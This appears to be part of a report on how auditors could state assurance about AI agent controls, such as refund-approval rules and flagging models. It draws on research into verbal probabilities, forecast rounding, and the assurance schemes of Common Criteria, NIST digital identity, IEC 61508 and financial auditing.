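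In the health studies pooled by *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, people took "rare" to mean 10% and "very likely" to mean 84% on average, but individual answers varied widely. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* concludes that researchers are united in criticising verbal terms used alone.

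These findings may also apply to expert readers. Wintle and colleagues cite research in which even weather forecasters, who learn numbers for particular phrases, converted the phrases to numbers inconsistently when the context changed. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported how two IPCC authors reacted to the international survey. One thought the panel should consider it carefully. The other, N. H. Ravindranath, saw no reason to change, arguing that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the descriptions and none had seriously objected. Policymakers may well read the reports better than the public does, but the lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood the descriptions as intended, because people tend to assume that others share their interpretation and so have no reason to complain.

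### A shared word with a local figure

The IPCC research supports combining words with numbers, an approach that could suit agent controls. Budescu recommends keeping shared terms and always giving a numerical range with them, but letting authors narrow the range when their evidence justifies it. If "likely" normally means 60–85%, for example, they could write "likely (65–75%)" for a particular finding.

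Readers notice when the same word is paired with a narrower numerical range. In the Illinois experiment, one group saw the IPCC's full ranges and another saw narrower ones. For "very likely", readers' own ranges were typically 23 points wide in the first group and 11 in the second.

The Illinois results also show why the auditor's claim must be precise. Readers gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a sea-level rise of 4 metres. Budescu and colleagues suggest that describing an event vaguely may affect how people read the probability, but acknowledge that the two sentences differed in other ways. Similarly, a buyer might take "moderate" to mean stronger assurance in "moderate assurance that the approval control is effective" than in "moderate assurance that the model flags at least 97% of split refunds".

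### Limited and reasonable assurance

In reports on company information, "reasonable" assurance is a higher level than "limited" assurance. *Managing Expectations* (2025) compares how MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors, and experienced auditors judged sustainability information that carried one level or the other. The students could tell the levels apart, but compared with the auditors, they lowered their confidence too little when assurance was limited. Another version of the paper reports that investors distinguished the levels whether the company wrote its disclosures mainly for investors or for a broader group.

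The students understood the order of the levels but not how far apart they are. Suppose, with invented figures, that auditors' confidence falls from 90 to 60 out of 100 when assurance drops from reasonable to limited, while buyers' confidence falls only from 90 to 80. The buyers would rank two products correctly but still trust the weaker one too much. Auditors' confidence is an imperfect benchmark because they could also misjudge how reliable the information is, but they do know how much less work a limited engagement involves.

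Other experiments conflict with this result. In one questionnaire on sustainability reports, assurance made the reports seem more reliable, but the level of assurance had a significant effect only in combination with the type of provider, an accountant or a specialist consultant. In an experiment with 153 non-expert readers of environmental reports, bad news was more believable than good news when there was no assurance. Either level of assurance removed that difference.

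The method may explain part of the conflict, because each of those 153 readers saw only one version of the report and couldn't compare a limited-assurance conclusion with a reasonable-assurance one. A buyer choosing between two refund agents could compare their certificates and at least see that the wording differs, but a regulator who reads a single certificate could not.

Accountants also issue hybrid reports, which give reasonable assurance on some disclosures and limited assurance on others (Sheldon, 2016, *User Perceptions of CSR Disclosure Credibility with Reasonable, Limited and Hybrid Assurances*). An agent audit would often need this form. For example, Company A's rule might warrant high assurance for refunds made through its website but only limited assurance for refunds issued by phone. A reader who remembered only "high" would apply it to both.

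### Whether precise numbers mislead

People generally prefer to express uncertainty in words. According to Ho and colleagues, they may avoid exact figures partly because these can give a false sense of precision. But numbers can make the author more accountable and expose errors of judgement. An auditor who writes "moderate" is harder to prove wrong than one who writes "fewer than 3% of requests", so auditors have a reason to prefer the word even when the figure would be more useful to the buyer.

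Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, used survey experiments with national security professionals to test the worry about false precision. Contrary to conventional wisdom, decision makers who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. But when participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers worsened their overconfidence, especially among those whose estimates were poor.

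Much of the danger in these results comes from the author of the number. The results do not settle whether a precise figure makes its author look more confident or competent, because a decision maker could admire an analyst's precision and still wait for more information. Looking more confident or competent would matter in a competitive market for audits, where a firm that reports "98.50% effective" might be hired over a more careful firm that reports "between 97% and 99%".

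The overconfidence finding applies to an auditor's degree of belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the control works", not to a count of test results. An auditor who reports both should keep them separate, or the buyer may trust the judgement as much as the count.

### What coarse categories cost

Vague wording can also mislead readers. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) give an example in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff internally estimated that the exiles invading Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro's government. Their written advice to President Kennedy said the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean favourable odds.

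Defenders of verbal scales argue that world politics is too complex for finer distinctions. If so, rounding a numerical forecast into a broad category should not make it less accurate. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. The 380 questions covered topics such as elections, economic growth and nuclear tests.

The forecasters gave percentages, and the researchers later rounded each one to the midpoint of a broader band. With three equal bands, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. The table shows how much the average score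 worsened after rounding.

| Forecasters | Seven bands, US intelligence scale | Seven equal bands | Three equal bands | Two equal bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters, the top 2% | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Friedman and colleagues emphasise that coarse categories waste information. This is clearly true of two or three bands, but seven bands lose very little information for most forecasters. The results are therefore a stronger argument against scales with few levels than against levels as such. The very large percentage losses for superforecasters, such as a median of 54.7% with three bands, need some care because their original scores were so low that a small increase is a large percentage.

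Rounding probabilities into wide bands hurts the best forecasters most, because they can more often justify forecasts close to 0% or 100%. Suppose a forecaster gives 95% to many events, and 95% of them happen. Her expected Brier score is 0.0475. Rounding her forecasts to 83.3%, the midpoint of the highest of three equal bands, raises the score to about 0.061, which is 29% worse. The same rounding worsens the score by only about 4% for a forecaster who correctly gives 75%.

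Claims about controls usually concern rare failures, so they sit at the same end of the scale. Miss rates of 0.1% and 10% would both fall in the lowest of three equal bands, whose midpoint is 16.7%. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision improved accuracy most for very rare events. Narrower bands at the extremes can recover much of the lost accuracy. The US intelligence scale, which has such bands, cut the superforecasters' average loss from 40.4% to 6.1% without adding any bands. Limits at 10%, 1% and 0.1% would apply the same idea to agent controls.

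#### Evidence for rounding

The tournament also provides some evidence that forecasts can be falsely precise. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme forecasts into seven equal bands slightly improved the median score, by 0.5%, but worsened the average by 3.4%. Under another scoring rule, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding these forecasts improved both the median and the average. Many ordinary forecasters were apparently overconfident, and rounding reduced the penalty for their mistakes. Superforecasters did not benefit in this way.

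Friedman and colleagues also calculated how many bands a question needed for rounding to cause no detectable loss. Questions needed about six bands on average, and 42% needed more than seven. A typical superforecaster could use about 11 bands reliably. This method is cautious and may understate people's ability, but the results give little support for stating a judgement to the nearest percentage point. When free to choose, the forecasters used multiples of five about three-quarters of the time.

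Forecasters' ability to make fine distinctions depended more on practice than on talent. Those who had an hour of training in probability or worked in teams could use more bands, while education and numeracy made little difference. Auditors could take the same training, but they would have less chance to learn from results. The answer to a tournament question is known within months, while a weakness in a control may go unnoticed for years if nobody attacks it.

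#### From forecasts to assurance levels

A forecast and an assurance level describe different things. Friedman and colleagues treat low, moderate and high confidence as three bands of probability because many analysts use the terms that way, but they acknowledge that confidence and probability are different concepts. For example, most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Similarly, if an auditor had strong evidence that a control was weak but reported only "high", readers would not learn that the control was weak. They might then trust it, and the tournament data don't measure how often that would happen.

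The rounding calculations also assume that everyone reads a band as its midpoint. The IPCC experiments show that readers disagree about what a word means, so verbal levels probably lose more in practice than the table shows. Printing the range beside the word would reduce this extra loss but not the loss from the band's width.

### A test for agent controls

The same methods could test audit statements about agents. Researchers would simulate a flagging model whose true miss rate they know and test it on 400 split refunds. They would then write several fictional statements about the claim that the model misses fewer than 5% of split refunds, each describing the test result differently. Each participating buyer, regulator or insurer would read one statement.

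| Form | Statement |
|---|---|
| Level alone | Moderate assurance |
| Level with criteria | Moderate assurance (an outside firm ran at least 300 tests) |
| Count with interval | 6 misses in 400 tests; 95% interval from about 0.6% to 3.2% |
| Bare percentage | Miss rate of 1.50% |
| Level with count | Moderate assurance; 6 misses in 400 tests |

Participants would estimate how many of the next 1,000 split refunds the model will miss, set the largest refund the agent may issue alone, and decide whether to pay for more tests. They would also rate the auditor's competence, which would show whether people are more impressed by "1.50%" than by the same result with an interval. In a second task, they would choose between this model and a rule with high assurance for single refunds only. Anyone worried about split refunds should choose the model, so the researchers could count how many people choose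 the rule just because its assurance level is higher.

The researchers would need about 390 participants per form for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct choices from 50% with one form to 60% with another. Professional buyers are hard to recruit in such numbers, but about 95 per form would be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 70%. Auditors should complete the same tasks. The true miss rate is known, so the researchers could check both groups against it instead of assuming that the auditors' confidence is correct.

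## How security, safety and financial auditing have stated assurance

Other fields have decades of experience with how people use, stretch and misread statements of assurance. Laboratories that certify the security of IT products grade their work on seven levels. Identity specialists once gave a whole login system a single level, safety engineers tie their levels to failure probabilities, and accountants describe assurance as either "reasonable" or "limited". Each approach ran into problems that could also affect audits of AI agents.

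### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. According to NIAP (2023), which oversees these evaluations in the United States, 31 nations use it. The vendor writes a "security target" that describes the parts of the product being evaluated, the threats they face and the security functions they provide. A laboratory then checks those claims, and a national body issues a certificate.

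The evaluation assurance level (EAL) measures the laboratory's work, not the product's security. The levels in Common Criteria (2022) run from EAL1, "functionally tested", to EAL7, "formally verified design and tested". Each level is a fixed package of requirements from many areas. The table shows four of them. Within each row, a higher number means more demanding work.

| Area | EAL1 | EAL2 | EAL3 | EAL4 | EAL5 | EAL6 | EAL7 |
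|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of interfaces | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Source code and similar detail | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Independent testing | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Vulnerability assessment | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

EAL2 and EAL3 have the same requirement for vulnerability assessment, so a buyer who worries mainly about attackers gains less from EAL3 than they might expect from the higher number. The laboratory does not have to examine source code until EAL4.

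A vendor can add requirements to a level, and the certificate then carries a plus sign, as in "EAL2+". The standard does not allow an "EAL4 minus" for a product that falls short of EAL4 in one area. Such a product can only claim EAL3 with additions. This rule preserves the minimum requirements for each level, but the plus sign can stand for different additions. In Common Criteria's *Archived Protection Profiles*, the addition to EAL2 is a procedure for fixing flaws in one case and a model of the security policy in another.

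#### Same level, different claims

In October 2002, Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a certificate at EAL4, with an added requirement for fixing flaws. The laboratory had evaluated it against a protection profile, a reusable set of security requirements for one type of product. This profile was written for settings with cooperative users and casual or accidental breaches, not determined, well-funded attackers. The certificate was therefore fairly strong evidence that Windows 2000 provided a fairly modest level of protection.

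The profile described its intended environment as having a "moderate" level of risk. Jonathan Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, called that word very unfortunate. In *Windows 2000 declared secure* (2002), he blamed a form of "grade inflation". He thought the people behind Common Criteria feared that assurance would look impossibly difficult, so they modestly exaggerated how effective the levels were. When Microsoft announced further certificates three years later, TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) noted that an EAL4 product is not necessarily more secure than an EAL2 product.

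Vendors could also choose a narrow scope for the evaluation. According to *EAL Certification is Dead*, a blog post by the security vendor Forum Systems, companies advertised a high assurance level without mentioning how little of the product the laboratory had evaluated. A retailer could do the same by certifying the refund rule on its website and leaving out refunds that staff issue by phone.

The assurance level alone is a poor basis for comparing even similar products. The US government had a protection profile for anti-virus software at EAL2+, so every product certified against it had to meet the same requirements. In 2018 Spain's certification body, the Centro Criptológico Nacional, reported an EAL2+ evaluation of a Panda Security product that records how other applications behave and classifies them. That evaluation used no protection profile, so the requirements came from the product's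 own security target. A buyer would have to read both the profile and the security target to find out whether the products defend against the same threats. The level also does not measure how often Panda's classifier is wrong, and an error rate of this kind would be the most important fact about Company B's flagging model.

#### The move to shared profiles

In September 2012, the CCRA Management Committee, which manages mutual recognition of certificates, agreed to rely more on protection profiles that governments, vendors and laboratories write together. According to its *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012), all member nations agreed that shared profiles would help make results repeatable and comparable. Two nations objected to a related plan to limit mutual recognition of other evaluations to EAL2. The US scheme, NIAP, went further and stopped accepting evaluations based on EALs from 2013, moving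 to profiles instead, according to the technology vendor Black Box.

A profile of this kind lists the security functions for one type of product and the tests a laboratory must carry out. Many profiles also require "exact conformance", which prevents an evaluation from going beyond the profile's scope. The result is closer to a pass or fail than to a level.

A shared profile for refund controls could require a control to hold single refunds over $500 and to catch refunds that a customer splits into smaller ones. Company A's rule would fail the second requirement. Company B's model would pass if it caught enough of the test cases. A buyer would learn from the two results which requirements each control met.

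Laboratories criticized the change. In atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), Gerald Krummeck, who headed a German evaluation laboratory, argued that products of the same type differ too much for any checklist to cover. He compared evaluators to doctors, saying he would accept a doctor who starts with a checklist but would leave one who could diagnose only the diseases on it. He preferred that evaluators use their judgement and explain it in writing, as judges do, so that a higher body could check the reasoning.

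One reader replied that the old process took so long and cost so much that laboratories certified products that vendors no longer sold. Another suggested that laboratories could make their results repeatable without a common checklist by documenting their test procedures in enough detail, and Krummeck agreed. His laboratory had a commercial interest in expert judgement, but the weakness he described is real, since whoever writes a refund profile could easily overlook split refunds.

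The old labels, the EALs, also survived the change and remain in the 2026 edition of the standard, according to iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 15408-5:2026* (2026). Keyfactor's *Common Criteria Evaluation*, a vendor's product documentation, warns that certification documents for shared profiles typically contain the label "EAL 1", which readers can mistake for a low grade even though it is what the profile requires.

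Nobody has good evidence on whether either approach made products safer. In *Information Assurance* (2006), the US Government Accountability Office found that the American scheme lacked performance measures and that its effectiveness was difficult to document. The case for shared profiles therefore rests on comparability rather than a measured fall in security failures.

Shared profiles would be harder to maintain for AI agents than for firewalls. A laboratory evaluates a particular version of a firewall, but a retailer may replace its agent's model, instructions and tools several times a year. Governments and vendors also had decades of experience with firewalls before they agreed on what a firewall profile should contain.

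### Digital identity

NIST's digital identity guidelines are for organisations that need to know who is using an online service. Earlier editions used a single level of assurance, from 1 to 4, for both identity proofing, which checks that people are who they claim to be, and authentication, which checks that the same person has returned. The overall level was the lowest that any part reached, as in the weakest-link rule.

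Using a single level for both identity proofing and authentication caused trouble for services that need one but not the other. For example, a service for reporting misconduct anonymously needs a strong login so that nobody else can read a user's reports, but asking for a passport would defeat its purpose. Under a single level, the lack of identity proofing would keep the service at the lowest level however strong its login was. NIST's *Change Log* gives strong authentication of pseudonymous users as an example of why the 2017 edition separated the levels.

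The current edition of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Galluzzo and colleagues, 2025) keeps three separate scales. The third covers federation, in which one organisation accepts a login carried out by another. The table gives a simplified version of the requirements.

| Scale | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (IAL) | Basic checks that the claimed identity exists and belongs to the person | More evidence and stricter checks | An on-site session with a trained agent, who also collects a biometric such as a fingerprint |
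| Authentication (AAL) | One factor, such as a password, is enough | Two factors, with a phishing-resistant option | A phishing-resistant login with a cryptographic key that nobody can copy from the device |
| Federation (FAL) | A protected message confirms the login | Stronger protection against forged or stolen messages | The user also proves possession of a key or device to the receiving organisation |

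The misconduct service can now require AAL3 without any identity proofing. But buyers can no longer rank some services overall. A service with IAL2 and AAL3 is better at recognising a returning user than one with IAL3 and AAL2, but it has weaker evidence of who that user is. A buyer has to decide which matters more, a choice that was not visible under the single level.

The levels' requirements also change between editions. IAL1 required no identity proofing in the 2017 edition but requires some in the 2025 edition. HYPR, a vendor of login technology, notes that the 2025 edition relaxed some hardware requirements for AAL3. A certificate that lists "IAL1" or "AAL3" is therefore ambiguous unless it gives the edition. The abbreviation "AAL" is ambiguous too, because it also stands for the AI Assurance Levels.

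#### A class or a list of methods

OpenID Connect, a common protocol for federated logins, can express assurance both as a level and as a description of the implementation. When a login provider confirms a user's identity to an online shop, it can include an "acr" value, which names the class of assurance that the login satisfied, and an "amr" value, which lists the methods used, such as "pwd" for a password or "fpt" for a fingerprint.

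Jones, Hunt and Nadalin (2017) define 20 names for authentication methods in the internet standard *Authentication Method Reference Values* (RFC 8176). They warn that relying on particular methods tends to make a system more brittle than relying on a class. The right methods change over time, because attackers find ways around old ones and developers introduce new ones.

Suppose a shop's software accepts only logins that combine a password with a code sent by text message. Criminals later learn to take over phone numbers, and the login provider offers customers hardware keys instead. The shop will keep accepting the weaker logins and rejecting the stronger ones until someone rewrites its software. If the shop had asked for a class of login methods rather than one specific method, the provider could have removed text messages from the class and added hardware keys without any change to the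 shop's software.

Jones and colleagues also kept the method names deliberately broad. The name "fpt" covers fingerprint sensors and algorithms with different error rates, because many shops only need to know that a fingerprint matched. They argue that finer distinctions would make it harder for systems to work together, since each shop would have to learn that several names mean the same thing for its purposes.

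A contract for an AI agent could have the same problem if it names a fixed set of prompt-injection attacks to test against, since such tests lose value as models improve. A contract that instead requires a class would last longer if experts regularly updated the criteria for that class. But someone has to keep the criteria current, and a buyer who sees only the class cannot tell whether they have done it well.

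The argument for broad names depends on trust. Jones and colleagues write that a shop shouldn't use a login provider it doesn't trust to act reasonably. Buyers of AI agents often want an audit because they don't yet have that trust, so they may need to know the methods even when the class is the better basis for an automatic decision. OpenID Connect lets a provider send both the class and the methods, and an auditor could likewise report both a level and the evidence behind it.

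### Functional safety

Some safety systems stay idle until something goes wrong. For example, a chemical plant may have a valve that closes when the pressure in a tank gets too high. IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, grades such functions with four safety integrity levels (SILs). Lundteigen and Rausand's course slides, *Chapter 2. Concepts and Requirements*, give the standard's failure bands for each level.

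| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers use the middle column for functions that rarely have to act, like the valve, and the last column for functions that act often or continuously. The upper limits in the middle column are 10%, 1% and 0.1% for SIL 1 to SIL 3, and an industry could use the same limits to define shared failure-rate bands for agent controls.

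These bands apply to random hardware failures, such as a part that wears out. For a single component that engineers test at regular intervals, a common approximation is

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T / 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that go unnoticed between tests, and T is the time between tests. The division by two reflects the fact that a failure happens, on average, halfway between two tests. If a valve has two such failures per million hours and engineers test it once a year, the result is about 0.9%, in the SIL 2 band. If they test it every three years, the result rises to about 2.6%, in the SIL 1 band. The valve is the same, so a claim about its level has to include the maintenance schedule.

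#### Why software resists a failure probability

Software doesn't wear out, but a fault in its design causes the same failure whenever its triggering conditions occur. How often the software fails therefore depends on how often those conditions arise, which can differ greatly between two plants running identical software. PR electronics' *SIL Part 3* explains that such failures continue until someone redesigns the part that causes them.

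Testing can measure a failure rate if the test conditions match real use, but demonstrating a low rate takes an impractical amount of testing. Showing with 95% confidence that a function fails on fewer than 0.01% of demands, the upper limit for SIL 4, takes about 30,000 independent demands without a failure. For a continuous function, the SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour would take about 300 million hours of failure-free operation, or 34,000 years. Engineers could shorten this by running many copies at once, but fixing a fault changes the software, and the earlier test results may no longer apply.

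IEC 61508 deals with software mainly by requiring certain processes. Its tables recommend development and testing techniques, with stronger recommendations at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). IEC (2010) describes worked examples of these tables and separate methods for calculating hardware failure probabilities. The reasoning is that more rigorous work should leave fewer faults, but following a process for SIL 3 does not demonstrate a failure rate below 0.1%.

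Using one label for both makes that mistake more likely. The 2010 edition introduced a separate term, "systematic capability", for protection against design faults. Engineers now check a safety function's systematic capability, built-in redundancy and calculated probability of hardware failure. The weakest of the three limits the SIL they can claim for the function.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows the danger of giving software the kind of failure probability used for hardware. Before the machine had caused any known harm, its manufacturer's safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the machine's history in 1993, found no justification for this figure. The analysis had considered hardware faults in the computer but not errors in its program. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine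 gave six patients massive overdoses, and investigators traced some of them to software errors.

Company A's refund rule resembles the software in a safety system, because its faults are design faults. Company B's flagging model is harder to classify. Its mistakes also come from its design and training, but testers can estimate its miss rate. If that rate were 1.5%, the model would fall in the SIL 1 band on the number alone.

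The comparison with SILs doesn't hold when someone is trying to defeat the control. A dishonest customer can keep changing a refund request until the model misses it, whereas the pressure in a tank doesn't adapt to a valve's weaknesses.

### Financial and sustainability assurance

Accountants share two terms for levels of assurance, "reasonable" and "limited". ISAE 3000, an international standard, sets out how they provide either level on information other than past financial statements, such as a company's carbon emissions. Audits of financial statements, which have their own standards, provide reasonable assurance. ISSA 5000, a newer standard for sustainability information, keeps the same two levels and applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

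Reasonable and limited assurance differ in how much risk the accountant accepts of drawing the wrong conclusion when the information contains a material error, meaning one large or serious enough to affect a reader's decisions. Reasonable assurance requires the accountant to reduce this risk to an acceptably low level. Limited assurance involves less work and a higher risk, but the result must still be meaningful to readers.

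The wording of the conclusion also differs. In a reasonable-assurance report on Company A's refund control, an accountant could write, "In our opinion, the control operated effectively in all material respects." In a limited-assurance report, the accountant might instead write that nothing had come to their attention to suggest that the control had not operated effectively, a conclusion that depends heavily on how thoroughly they looked.

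#### Why there is no percentage

ISAE 3000 does not assign percentages to its assurance levels, such as 95% confidence for reasonable assurance or 70% for limited assurance. An accountant can calculate a confidence level for part of the work. For example, if 59 randomly chosen refunds all have a valid approval, the accountant can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the refunds in the population sampled lack one. But the accountant may also have interviewed managers, read the code and checked whether the list of refunds is complete. These kinds of evidence have no common failure rate, and inventing a percentage for each would raise the same problems that Graydon and Holloway found in calculated confidence.

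Some errors are also more serious than others. Ten missing approvals for $501 refunds may matter less than one for a $50,000 refund, and an approval forged by an employee is more worrying than a misfiled one. These errors would count equally in a single percentage unless the accountant first decided how to weight them, which again requires judgement.

Limited assurance is hard to interpret because it has no percentage attached. It can range from just above a trivial increase in readers' confidence to just below reasonable assurance, so two accountants can use the same term after doing very different amounts of work. ISAE 3000 therefore requires the report to summarize the work done. A limited assurance report must also state that the accountant did less work than reasonable assurance requires and that the assurance is substantially lower. This statement is useful because readers in the experiment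 with MBA students lowered their confidence too little when assurance was limited.

#### How others review the judgement

Accountants must record their work in enough detail for an experienced colleague not involved in the engagement to understand what they did, what they found and why they reached their conclusion. On some engagements, a second accountant reviews the main judgements before the firm issues its report. Regulators in many countries inspect the files of firms that audit public companies. Like Krummeck's proposal for product evaluations, this system leaves room for judgement but requires the accountant to defend it.

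The system can fail, as it did with the German payments company Wirecard. The accounting firm EY gave clean opinions on Wirecard's accounts for about a decade, in much the same standard wording that honest companies received, so investors could not tell from the wording that the audit was weak. In June 2020, Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash probably did not exist. In 2023, long after investors had lost their money, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of public-interest companies for two years.

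An auditor who believes forged bank documents might report "99% confidence" as readily as "reasonable assurance", so a number would not necessarily have helped. A description of how EY confirmed the cash would have been more useful, because an experienced reader might have noticed if the evidence came from someone other than the bank.

The accountants' terms get their meaning from shared professional training, licences, detailed accounting rules and a long record of inspections and court cases. AI auditors cannot yet rely on many of these. Someone who audits refund agents and writes "reasonable assurance" would benefit from the accounting profession's reputation without being subject to its checks, unless the engagement followed the standards. Financial audits also mostly cover a past period, whereas a company that deploys an agent wants to know whether its controls will work next month.

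### Comparability, judgement and precision

| Scheme | What supports comparison | Where judgement remains | Form of the result | A failure or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | A shared profile for one type of product | Writing the profile and searching for vulnerabilities | A level, or a pass against a profile | High levels for narrow or undemanding claims |
| Digital identity | Separate levels for separate questions | Choosing the levels that a service needs | Three levels on each of three scales | Levels that change meaning; lists of methods that go out of date |
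| Functional safety | Common failure bands for hardware | Predicting the conditions of use and preventing design faults | Bands with limits a factor of ten apart | A tiny probability that ignored software errors |
| Financial and sustainability assurance | Common standards and wording | Deciding what is material and how much evidence is enough | Two levels and a written conclusion | Clean opinions on false accounts |

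Comparisons in Common Criteria and digital identity improved when people narrowed what each result described. Common Criteria moved towards requirements specific to a product type, and NIST divided one level into three. Neither change gave vendors more freedom to invent their own measures. Vendors already had that freedom when they wrote their own security targets, and some used it to make a narrow evaluation look impressive. These two histories are therefore evidence against both purely local measures and a general scale for every control and claim.

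All four schemes still depend on judgement, though different people exercise it. Whoever writes a protection profile decides in advance which attacks matter, so an evaluator has less freedom and everyone who uses the profile shares its omissions. In financial auditing, the accountant decides during the engagement and others review the decision. For a familiar control such as Company A's payment rule, people may know enough to write good requirements beforehand. Company B's flagging model is newer and harder to predict, so a written explanation and a second opinion are more valuable.

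Functional safety has the strongest case for numbers, because engineers can often observe how frequently similar components fail, but its safety integrity level (SIL) bands are still a factor of ten wide. The Therac-25 analysis used far more exact figures than these bands but was much less informative. The "reasonable assurance" given in the Wirecard audits avoided false precision but did not warn investors. An auditor who reports that a flagging model is "98.50% effective" is claiming more precision than a SIL band provides for a valve.
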